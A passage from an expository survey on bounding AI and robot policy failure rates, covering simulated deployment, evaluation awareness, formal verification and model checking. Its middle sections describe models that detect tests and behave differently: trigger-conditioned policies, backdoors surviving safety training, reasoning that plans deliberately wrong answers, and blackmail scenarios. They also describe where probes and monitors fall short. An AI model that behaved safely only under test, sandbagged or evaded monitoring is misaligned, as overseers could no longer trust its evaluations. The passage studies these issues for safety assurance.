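| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Standard tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as evaluations came from users trying out the model or wanting help with homework.

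These figures also put a lower limit on the total variation distance d, since d is at least as large as the difference in the probability of any single event. The probability that the copy classifies the trace as an evaluation is at least 98.9% for the standard tests and 5.4% in real use, so d is at least 0.93. Adding d to a bound on the failure rate from those tests would show, at best, that the model fails less than about 94% of the time in real use.

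For the simulated deployment, the same comparison shows only that d is at least 0.0026. That minimum is 260 per 100,000, which is higher than most of the rates the researchers wanted to forecast. So even a very realistic simulation can't support a useful guarantee based on d. Trust in the simulation has to be based on how accurate its past forecasts were.

The measurements may not hold for newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. A model better at recognising evaluations might detect details of a simulated deployment that GPT-5.2 missed, and a model that deliberately behaved differently under test would need only one reliable clue that it was being tested.

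### A version for outside testers

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Williams and colleagues tried replacing them with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publish their 2023 and 2024 chats with older ChatGPT models. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less in a given way were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

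*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where public chats fail to predict a model's behaviour in use. About two-thirds of the conversations used had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools or longer tasks, including calculator hacking, as for the other kinds. The average therefore hides a poor match in the situations that matter most for agents. However, conversations from WildChat did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, so old conversations can reveal a fault that no model had when people wrote them.

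Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error across types of dishonesty and other misalignment rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### What replayed conversations leave out

The simulation covers one reply at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned misbehaviour that a grader could find in a single reply. If a model gradually talks a user into a bad decision, each reply may look harmless. The earlier replies in the prefix also come from the older model, not the candidate.

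The sample size also limits how rare a failure the method can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

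That would not help with situations that old conversations don't contain. If a new model can make payments and its predecessor could not, no user will have asked the predecessor to pay a bill, and none of the prefixes will lead to a payment. Users may also give a more capable model tasks they would not have given the old one. The researchers tested their method on successive versions of GPT-5, whose users wanted broadly similar things, and they warn against taking the results as evidence that it would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

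## Policies whose behaviour depends on being tested

A policy that can recognise a test may behave safely when tested and unsafely once deployed. More rollouts of the same test won't reveal this, because they only show how the policy behaves during the test. The tester needs a different test or evidence other than traces.

### Two policies that fit the same traces

Suppose policy A always brakes for pedestrians, while policy B brakes for them only on the company's test track. Traces from the track can't distinguish the two policies. If the tester initially thought A was 100 times more likely than B, the odds should still be 100 to 1 after a million rollouts on the track in which the car brakes for every pedestrian.

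Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls the general question the Alignment Verifiability Problem: can a finite test of behaviour establish which policy a system has learned? In his framework, a policy chooses its actions from the history so far and a signal that is correlated with whether a test is under way. The signal may be an explicit notice, or just a style of question that is more common in tests. He makes three assumptions:

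- The tester observes behaviour in only some of the possible histories.
- The candidate policies include some that respond to the signal.
- Two of the candidates agree on every history in the test but differ on others.

Any possible test record is then as likely under one of these two policies as under the other, so no method that uses only the record can tell the policies apart better than chance.

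The result depends mostly on the third assumption, which is simply that the candidates include two such policies. Whether this holds depends on how rich the set of candidates is. If a developer could prove that a policy is too simple to represent its context, a finite test might be enough to identify it, but developers have no such proof for large neural networks.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are there only half the time. One policy avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route when it sees guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. He ran each policy 100,000 times in both settings:

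| Policy | Failures in the test | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes short cuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second policy did slightly better in the test. It failed eight times in 100,000 rollouts, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.014% on its failure rate, but its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that bound.

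A policy can behave differently under test even if it has no intention to deceive. It might fail without guardrails because it never learned to cross without them, and its test traces could look the same as a deceptive policy's.

The signal does limit how far behaviour can diverge. If nothing that the policy observes differs between test and use, its behaviour can't differ either. Santos-Grueiro proves that the total variation distance between its actions in the two settings is at most

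√(2I)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the policy's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. A value of 0.69 would settle the question completely. To guarantee a difference below 1 in 10,000, I would have to be under 0.000000005, and no tester could show that for a realistic test.

### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the tester's error can be. He compares a safe policy with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when a trigger is present. One of his examples is a driverless car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region. Four quantities matter:

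- ε is the highest chance that a situation in the test contains the trigger.
- δ is the lowest chance that a situation in use contains it.
- m is the number of test rollouts, which the tester draws independently.
- L is the difference in expected harm with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we count only failures, it is the difference in failure probability.

The tester may use any method to estimate the unknown policy's risk in use from the traces. For at least one of the two policies, the average size of the error will be no less than

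(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

The proof takes four steps:

1. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, no trigger appears in any of the m rollouts. The traces then contain no information about which policy produced them.
2. The two policies' risks in use differ by at least δL. An estimate below the midpoint between them is therefore wrong by at least δL/2 if the policy is unsafe, and an estimate above it is wrong by at least δL/2 if the policy is safe.
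3. Suppose a coin toss decides which policy the tester gets. If no trigger has appeared, the estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint half the time, so the average error is at least δL/4. Multiplying by the chance that no trigger appears gives the bound.
4. The bound applies to the average over the two policies, so the error for at least one of them must be that large.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test situations and in half of all uses, the unsafe policy always fails when it appears, and neither policy fails otherwise. Then ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.5 and L = 1. With 1,000 rollouts, the bound is

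(0.5 × 1 / 4) × 0.9999^1,000 = 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.113

So the expected error is at least 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The unsafe policy will fail in half of its uses, but 90% of the time it gets a clean record and an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. The theorem understates the minimum error. Any estimate between 0 and 0.5 has errors for the two policies that add up to 0.5, so the average error after a test without triggers is 0.25, and the true minimum is about 0.23.

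More rollouts help if the trigger sometimes occurs in the test. With 30,000 rollouts, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the bound falls to 0.006. But if the trigger never occurs in the test, the bound stays at 0.125 however many rollouts the tester runs.

### Testers who choose their situations

A tester doesn't have to draw situations at random. Srivastava's second theorem covers an adaptive tester, who chooses each situation in the light of earlier results and can go outside the test distribution. To make this freedom useless, he considers unsafe policies whose triggers are scattered as if at random. Whatever situation the tester picks next, it has a chance ε of being a trigger. The minimum error is then

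(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than before. It is weaker because triggers scattered at random are, on average, just as rare in use as in the test, so the unsafe policy fails only about once in 10,000 uses. To get a large gap between test and use against an adaptive tester, Srivastava must assume that the triggers depend on a secret the tester doesn't have, and that certain cryptographic problems are too hard to solve.

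Ordinary triggers, such as snow, are easier to find. The difficulty is thinking of them, but a tester who suspects that snow matters can run 300 snowy trips, even if snow was rare in the original test.

Both theorems describe the worst case. They show that some pair of policies would defeat any tester who relies on traces, but not that training is likely to produce the unsafe one. Srivastava says that his bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

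### How likely training is to produce such a policy

A developer can answer the theorems by giving reasons to think that a policy that passes its tests is also safe elsewhere. Engineers reason similarly when they draw a simple curve through ten points on a graph and make good predictions from it, although infinitely many other curves fit the same points. A policy that is safe everywhere seems simpler than one that is safe only when tested, training may not have rewarded the difference, and an examination of the network may show no sign of it. These reasons could make the safe policy much more likely, though they don't prove that the policy is safe.

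We can work out how much this reply has to achieve. Let r be the probability, before the test, that the policy has the trigger in our example. After m clean rollouts, the probability is

r(1 − ε)^m / [r(1 − ε)^m + 1 − r]

If r is 1%, then 1,000 clean rollouts lower it only to 0.91%. The policy's expected failure probability in use is half that, or 0.45%, which is 45 times a target of 1 in 10,000. To meet the target, the developer would have to start with r below about 1 in 4,500. Almost all the confidence would have to come from the argument about training and simplicity, but a general preference for simple explanations can't justify an r that small.

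Santos-Grueiro tested the argument from simplicity directly. He fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one harmless label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described ordinary use. After about 1,500 examples, it chose correctly on every new prompt tested. This shows that a network can easily learn a switch when trained on examples of it, but not that one would appear in training meant to make a model safe everywhere.

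The switch also depended on the exact wording of the instructions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them without changing their meaning, the model printed the right label only 15.9% of the time, and in two-thirds of cases it printed neither label. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong, but would hardly ever have seen the hidden behaviour, because the label for ordinary use appeared only once in 2,880 outputs.

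A policy's training history can be evidence against its safety as well as for it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to respond to triggers and found that this behaviour could persist through later safety training. So a developer can't assume that safety training removes an existing trigger.

Ordinary training can also make models better at noticing tests, or at least more inclined to mention them. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared the open model OLMo 3 at three stages of training. The model mentioned tests in its written reasoning about equally often after the first two stages, but substantially more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 also mentions evaluations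 significantly more often than the company's earlier models did.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often models complied with requests when their outputs seemed to be observed and when they seemed not to be. The gap was above 1% in only five of 25 models, which supports the view that in most models compliance does not change much between the two conditions. But five in 25 is far more than 1 in 4,500, and a gap of under 1% could still be large compared with a target of 1 in 10,000.

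### Experiments that change what a model recognises

Models often behave more safely in traces where they mention being tested. This correlation is weak evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, because a crudely harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Stronger evidence would come from changing whether the model recognises a test while keeping the request the same.

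Researchers can steer a network by adding a pattern to its internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered several open reasoning models towards or away from awareness of a test, which significantly changed how safely the models behaved. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that both the size and the direction of the effect varied between models. A model may refuse more when it detects a test, or comply more readily because no real harm seems possible, so test results can overstate or understate its safety.

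The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become more active during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as we would expect if it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests.

Other researchers edit the written reasoning instead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises two such studies. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

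In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the models' written reasoning contained plans to give wrong answers because of how someone would use the results. Replacing that reasoning with ordinary reasoning restored correct answers in 2,402 of 2,419 cases. This shows that the reasoning can affect the answers, but the setting was designed to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show how often models reason this way elsewhere. The ordinary reasoning may also have helped simply by supplying the steps needed to solve the problem.

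### Why steering can exaggerate the effect

Steering can change more than the researcher intends. Feng and colleagues looked in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, for individual units that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being tested. They then held 5,000 of these units at their usual level for other text. In their main experiments, 12.6% to 51.8% of traces mentioned a test before this change, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. Doing the same to randomly chosen units had little effect.

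QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the change. These two results alone don't show that the model had been refusing because it recognised a test. Refusals also fell in traces that never mentioned one, and the missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall. Many of the same units also pushed the model directly towards refusing. When the team preserved that push and still suppressed the mentions of a test, about half of the lost refusals returned.

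This doesn't rule out an effect of recognition, because a model can recognise a test without writing about it. But it does mean that not all of a fall in refusals after steering can count as evidence of such an effect. The same caution applies to the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, since features for suspicious content might also help a model refuse suspicious requests in real use.

A model that behaves differently when tested may not be trying to hide misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that models may instead be trying to give researchers what they seem to expect. In its experiments on the open model GPT-OSS-20b, steering with features related to sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) raised awareness of tests about as much as steering with features related to scheming. The motive matters less than the size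 of the effect for estimating a failure rate, but it affects which new situations are likely to cause trouble.

Taken together, the experiments show that recognising a test can change the behaviour of some current models. They don't provide a correction factor that would apply to others. The error from even a moderate effect can be large, because models recognise many standard tests almost every time, as OpenAI found. Suppose that a model fails 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 1% of the time when it doesn't, and that it takes 99% of test situations and 5% of real ones for tests. Then

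failure rate in the test = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

failure rate in use = 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%

The rate in use is almost nine times the rate in the test.

### Evidence from inside the network

A policy that is safe everywhere and one that behaves safely only because it has detected a test can produce the same traces, but their internal activity may differ. Santos-Grueiro therefore suggests adding records of internal activity to the traces.

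A tester can't assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are harmless notes in computer code, more often in evaluations than in ordinary use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no mention of evaluation. A gap of 7 percentage points in the use of type hints remained. In a second, smaller model, the same procedure left a gap of 65 points. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models hardly ever mention a test in scenarios designed to reveal misaligned behaviour.

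A common way to examine a network's internal activity is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns that activity into a score. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt suggested an evaluation and the other a real user. They measured the probes' accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real-user prompt (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). For all six models, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7, although at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

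A score of 0.7 means that the probe puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues' probe for QwQ-32B scored higher, at 0.814, but they chose its layer by comparing results on the same 120 prompts used to calculate that score. Choosing the best of many layers this way tends to make the score slightly too high, as does choosing the best of 20 checkpoints.

Heidari and colleagues found the distinction between tests and real use in all six models, and in OLMo 3 even before any safety training, so detecting it with such a probe doesn't show whether a policy uses it to decide how safely to behave or merely represents it. To find that out, a tester has to alter the internal signal and see whether behaviour changes. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this to a model trained to behave differently in evaluations. With the signal altered, the model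 acted more as it would in real use, even though the prompt still contained a sign of a test.

When a probe looks for the trigger itself, Srivastava corrects for its errors the same way he corrects for a grader's. If the probe detects 90% of triggers and correctly identifies 90% of the situations without one, then by his sample-size formula about 62,000 situations from real use, and as many from the test, are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But a developer often has no situations from real use before release. If it did have 62,000 of them and half contained the trigger, running the policy in them would reveal the failures.

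### Translating internal activity into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic. One language model turns a snapshot of another model's internal activity into a written description, and a third model tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

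The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its internal activity referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". That makes the good behaviour less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model would have blackmailed a real engineer.

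The descriptions are often wrong about details of the text that the model has read, but they are more reliable about its general theme. Nobody can directly check what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers varied how realistic the scenarios were and compared tests with real use. The measured awareness changed as they expected.

The researchers classified each trace by sampling descriptions at 50 random points and flagging the trace if any description referred to an evaluation. The grader that read the descriptions agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. If every disagreement had been a false alarm, and false alarms had occurred independently in 3% of descriptions, 78% of harmless traces would have been flagged. In fact, only two of 50 traces from real use of Claude's coding tool were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With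 a sample of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

A check with error rates like these can still be more useful than extra rollouts. The policy discussed earlier has a 0.91% chance of having a trigger after 1,000 clean rollouts. If an internal check would catch 80% of policies with triggers and wrongly flag 4% of safe ones, finding nothing would lower that chance to 0.19%. This is a much larger change than the 1,000 rollouts achieved, but 0.19% is still nearly ten times the target. A flag would raise the chance to about 15%, which is a good reason to investigate but far from proof.

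The 80% is the hardest of these numbers to establish. To measure it, researchers need policies they know behave differently when tested, and the clearest examples are ones they trained to do so. Test-dependent behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training might look quite different inside the network, so a check that caught every deliberately trained case could still miss it.

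## What proofs about a policy add, and what they assume

A proof can cover a whole set of states at once, including situations that traces miss because no tester ran them. For example, we can prove that the square of every real number is at least zero without squaring them all, because the argument uses only properties that all real numbers share. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of a policy and its environment can sometimes prove that the policy never fails for every starting state in some range.

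A proof about a policy needs a mathematical model of the environment and a safety property precise enough for a computer to check. The computation it needs often grows very quickly with the size of the system.

### Reachability analysis

Suppose a robot moves along a platform with a charging dock in the middle. Its position x is its distance from the dock in metres, negative on one side and positive on the other, and the platform ends at −7 and 7. At each step, the policy moves the robot half of the way back to the dock, and the wheels slip by some amount w of up to 0.5 metres in either direction:

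next x = x − x/2 + w

The robot may start anywhere from 2 to 6. Reachability analysis carries this whole interval forward instead of picking points from it. Halving every position gives an interval from 1 to 3, which the slip widens to between 0.5 and 3.5. The second column of the table continues the calculation.

| Step | Exact range of positions | Range if the program bounds position and movement separately |
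|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 to 2.25 | −4.75 to 6.75 |
| 3 | −0.63 to 1.63 | −8.63 to 9.63 |

The exact ranges prove that the robot stays on the platform for three steps from each of infinitely many starting positions, with any slip within the limit.

With a neural network, a program can rarely compute the exact set, so it computes a larger set that certainly contains it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, the policy is safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The last column shows how an inconclusive result can arise. The program first finds that the policy moves the robot by −3 to −1, then adds every such movement to every position from 2 to 6. This includes impossible combinations, such as a robot at 2 metres moving back by 3. By the third step, the range extends beyond both ends of the platform,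 although the robot never comes near them.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a quick method that discards these links between quantities and a slower one that preserves them from step to step. A program can also split the starting interval. If it treats 2 to 4 and 4 to 6 separately, even the crude calculation gives −0.5 to 4.5 after one step instead of −1.5 to 5.5. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward calculation with a backward one, which starts from a target set and finds the earlier states that can lead to it.

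### Barrier certificates

The three steps in the table don't show what happens on the fourth. A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B(x) is at least 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) is below 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) is at least 0, then B is also at least 0 at every state that can come next.

A system that starts on the safe side of the boundary can then never cross it. For the robot, we can use

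B(x) = 6 − |x|

Every starting position is within 6 metres of the dock, so B is at least 0 there. B is below −1 beyond the ends of the platform. If the robot is within 6 metres of the dock, its next position is within 6/2 + 0.5 = 3.5 metres, where B is at least 2.5. The robot therefore never leaves the platform.

The calculation also shows how wrong the model can be before the proof fails. Halving 6 metres leaves 3, so the robot stays within 6 metres as long as the slip is no more than 3 metres, six times the assumed limit.

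### Certificates when chance has no limit

Some random disturbances, such as gusts of wind in many models of flight, have no largest possible size. No barrier is then impossible to cross, but a certificate can still limit the probability of crossing it. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, look for a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and is at least β at every unsafe state. Until the system reaches its goal or an unsafe state, V must also fall on average. The chance of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state is then at least

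1 − 1/β

This holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only games that lose money on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars. A higher chance would put the average outcome above one dollar. With β = 20, the certificate therefore guarantees at least a 95% chance of success.

Kong and colleagues trained neural-network policies and certificates together for four simulated systems. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. The certificates guaranteed all four policies at least a 95% chance of success, and their estimated success rate in simulation was 100%. A 5% limit on failure is no tighter than the 95% upper confidence bound from 59 rollouts without a failure. But the certificate's limit holds for every starting state in the set, whereas the rollout bound applies only to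 the average. Within the model, the certificate also avoids the rollout bound's 5% chance of being too low.

### How quickly the computation grows

Kong and colleagues check a certificate everywhere by dividing the state space into cells and bounding the function over each one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also uses cells. It finds every action the network could take somewhere in a cell, then assumes the network could take any of them at any point in that cell.

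With 100 intervals per variable, a system with one state variable has 100 cells, a system with two has 10,000, and a drone with 12 has 10^24. Kong and colleagues avoid much of this work by splitting only cells whose bounds are too loose and merging others, but the work still grows steeply with the number of variables. The table shows their results for a simple random process with an adjustable number of variables.

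| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method that they compared with theirs ran out of memory at three variables.

Symmetry can help when a system consists of many similar parts. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) studied platoons of simulated vehicles that follow a leader in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. They trained the policies and certificates together, then had a verification program search for states that broke the certificate's conditions. They added those states and nearby ones to the training data and repeated the process until the program found no more. This took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, but it did not finish for 30 or 300.

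Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle certificate for the longer platoons. Every following vehicle obeys the same equations and responds only to nearby vehicles, so the conditions for a vehicle in a long platoon should match those in a short one. The computing time stays at 37 minutes for any length because the program never checks the longer platoon.

The theorem about reuse has a gap. As stated, it pairs each vehicle in the new platoon with a different vehicle in the verified one, which is impossible if the new platoon is longer. The conditions for avoiding collisions involve only a vehicle and its neighbours, so the argument can probably be extended to longer platoons, but the results for 30 and 300 vehicles depend on that extension.

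The proof is also about a neural-network model of how the vehicles move. Zhou and colleagues add a safety margin for the model's error, based on the largest error they found on a grid of test points. If the error is larger between those points, the margin may be too small. They leave communication delays, disturbances and hardware tests to future work.

### Certificates built from samples

Kong and colleagues also tried a method without cells. They pick N states at random and adjust the last layer of the certificate's network until the conditions hold at all of them. Suppose the tester wants the conditions to fail on no more than a share ε of the state space, and accepts a chance δ of being wrong about this. The number of samples needed is

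N ≥ 2 × (ln(1/δ) + d) / ε

where d is the number of adjustable weights. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula. With a million samples, the method handled ten variables in 94 seconds. The uncovered region was at most 0.013% of the space, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

Nothing is proved inside that region, which may also be wider than its volume suggests. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the total volume is 41% as wide as the whole space along each axis. The system could pass through the uncovered region often, especially if the policy steers toward it. The ten-variable certificate gives a success probability of 99.9994%, but Kong and colleagues explain that this figure holds only if the conditions are also true in the uncovered region.

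A sample-based certificate is therefore closer to a failure-free record than to a full proof, though each sample checks a condition at one state instead of a whole rollout.

### Exact and statistical model checking

Model checking is an older method for systems with a finite number of states. A program explores every possible execution of a model and either confirms the property or returns a trace that violates it, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A probabilistic version calculates the exact chance of a violation. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, apply it to trained policies in four steps:

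1. Start from the initial state and ask the neural network for the probability of each action.
2. Use the model's rules to list every state that could come next, with its probability.
3. Repeat this for each new state until no more appear.
4. Calculate the probability of failure from the complete map of states and transitions.

The network can be any size because the program only has to query it. But the policy must have no memory, and the map can become very large. The map for a small game in which an agent avoids two moving obstacles had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions. The program took 22 minutes to find that the agent had an 84% chance of a collision within 100 steps.

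For one trained network playing a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, the exact chance of a collision was 0 if the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 if it chose actions at random according to their probabilities. The property had no time limit, so even a small chance of a fatal action at each step would eventually make a collision certain. A developer who plans to release the random version therefore can't rely on a safety proof for the version that always takes the most likely action.

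If the map is too large to build, a tester can run random simulations of the formal model instead. This is called statistical model checking, and it gives the same kind of confidence statement as ordinary rollouts. In deep statistical model checking, a neural network chooses the actions within the model. According to Mazouni and colleagues, Gros and colleagues tested this in 2022 on Racetrack, a game in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) notes that the method treats the network as a black box, so the tester doesn't need its weights. Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison of their two policies on games of Frozen Lake is another example of statistical model checking.

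The advantage of a formal model over an ordinary simulator is that its assumptions are explicit and a tester can use exact methods on the parts that are small enough. Sampling from the formal model is no more precise, since a given number of clean runs supports the same upper confidence bound in both.

### Guarantees for tasks the policy has not seen

A household robot will meet homes that were not in any test. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, treat each such environment as a task drawn at random from an unknown distribution. Their method has four steps:

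1. Draw a number of tasks at random.
2. Run the policy many times on each task, and calculate a lower confidence bound on its success rate there.
3. Count the tasks whose lower bound falls short of a required success rate.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound on the share of all tasks in which the policy's true success rate meets the requirement. The formula allows for the possibility that some of the bounds in step 2 are wrong.

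Suppose a tester draws 200 tasks, runs the policy 1,000 times on each and sees no failures. With the confidence settings that Schnitzer and colleagues used in their experiments, the lower bound on each task's success rate is 99.1%. Their formula then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the policy reaches this rate on about 93% of new tasks. Even if the tester knew the exact success rate on each of the 200 tasks, that share would rise only to 97.7%, because 200 tasks provide limited information about the rest.

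If adding a task takes no more time or money than adding a rollout, a better plan is to run the policy once on each of 200,000 tasks. If no run fails, the average failure probability is below 0.0023% at 99% confidence. Tasks with a success rate below 99.1% can then make up no more than about 0.25% of the total, because a larger share would push the average above that bound. Repeated rollouts on the same task make sense when each task is expensive to set up, as a real warehouse or kitchen would be.

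Schnitzer and colleagues checked their guarantees in four simulated environments, including two with a walking or running body whose mass and size varied between tasks. For each environment, they used 10 million trajectories to estimate the true share of tasks that met each requirement. The guaranteed share was never above this estimate and was usually close to it.

A method that first builds a model of the environment's transition probabilities gave looser bounds than the rollout-based method. Its bounds became much worse on a larger grid, while the rollout-based bounds hardly changed. But both sets of guarantees apply only to new tasks from the same distribution as the tested ones.

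### Model checking what a language model writes

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so a program can explore its outputs much as it explores the states of a game. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, build a tree of continuations from each prompt. They follow every token with a probability of at least 0.5%, drop any path whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000, and stop after 20 tokens. They also keep track of how much probability they have dropped. For any property of complete outputs, the true probability then lies between

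probability of kept outputs with the property

and

that probability + all dropped probability

Their first test used a small model, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens, that plans the manufacturing steps for a part. In the version with the most training data, none of the kept plans put the steps in the wrong order. As Spieker and colleagues point out, this doesn't certify that no violation exists. The dropped probability averaged 2.6%, which proves that the model produces a wrong order at most 2.6% of the time on average over the tested parts. About 115 random samples with no wrong orders would support the same limit with 95% confidence.

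The method is more useful for finding hidden faults. In a version trained on very little data, it found a wrongly ordered plan that had a probability of 0.35% and would never appear if the model always chose its most likely token.

The second test used a molecule generator with 87 million parameters and about 2,700 tokens. The program took about nine minutes per prompt, and for 181 of 200 prompts it found at least one complete output that was not a chemically valid molecule. Another program checked validity automatically, but few harms from a language-model agent are as easy to define.

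An agent's trace may also contain thousands of tokens, and almost every complete trace has a probability far below 1 in 10,000. With the same settings, the program would drop nearly everything, and the proved range would run from about 0 to 1. If the agent used tools, the program would also need a model of how the tools respond.

### A proof about the wrong model

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, flew a drone with three controllers. One was a linear controller that had been proved stable. The proof used a linear approximation of the drone's motion and did not account for the approximation's error. The other two were neural-network policies that had passed statistical model checking in a simulator, over a range of starting states 224 times as large as the linear controller's. All three worked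 in calm air. When the researchers turned on a powerful fan, the linear controller failed and the neural policies completed the course.

The fan didn't refute the proof, because the model contained no wind of that kind. The statistical results for the neural policies didn't cover the fan either, so they hadn't guaranteed the policies' success against it, and that success was new evidence. The experiment also compared different controllers, rather than a proof and a statistical test of the same controller. Statistical evidence can depend just as heavily on a model. Two neural policies from early in training passed in the first simulator, but neither completed the course in a more realistic one.

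We can combine a proof with uncertainty about its model. Let a be the chance that a real rollout breaks one of the proof's assumptions, and b the proved limit on the chance of a failure while the assumptions hold. Then

p ≤ a + b

For the robot on the platform, b is zero, so everything depends on a. The proof assumes that the policy receives the robot's true position. Suppose the position sensor sometimes freezes at a reading of 6 metres. The policy then commands the same 3-metre move at every step, and without slip, a robot that starts at 6 metres runs off the far end on the fifth step. If this happens in one rollout in 500, a test of 3,000 rollouts on the real robot has a 99.8% chance of revealing it. Further work on the proof would reveal it only if someone included a frozen sensor in the model.

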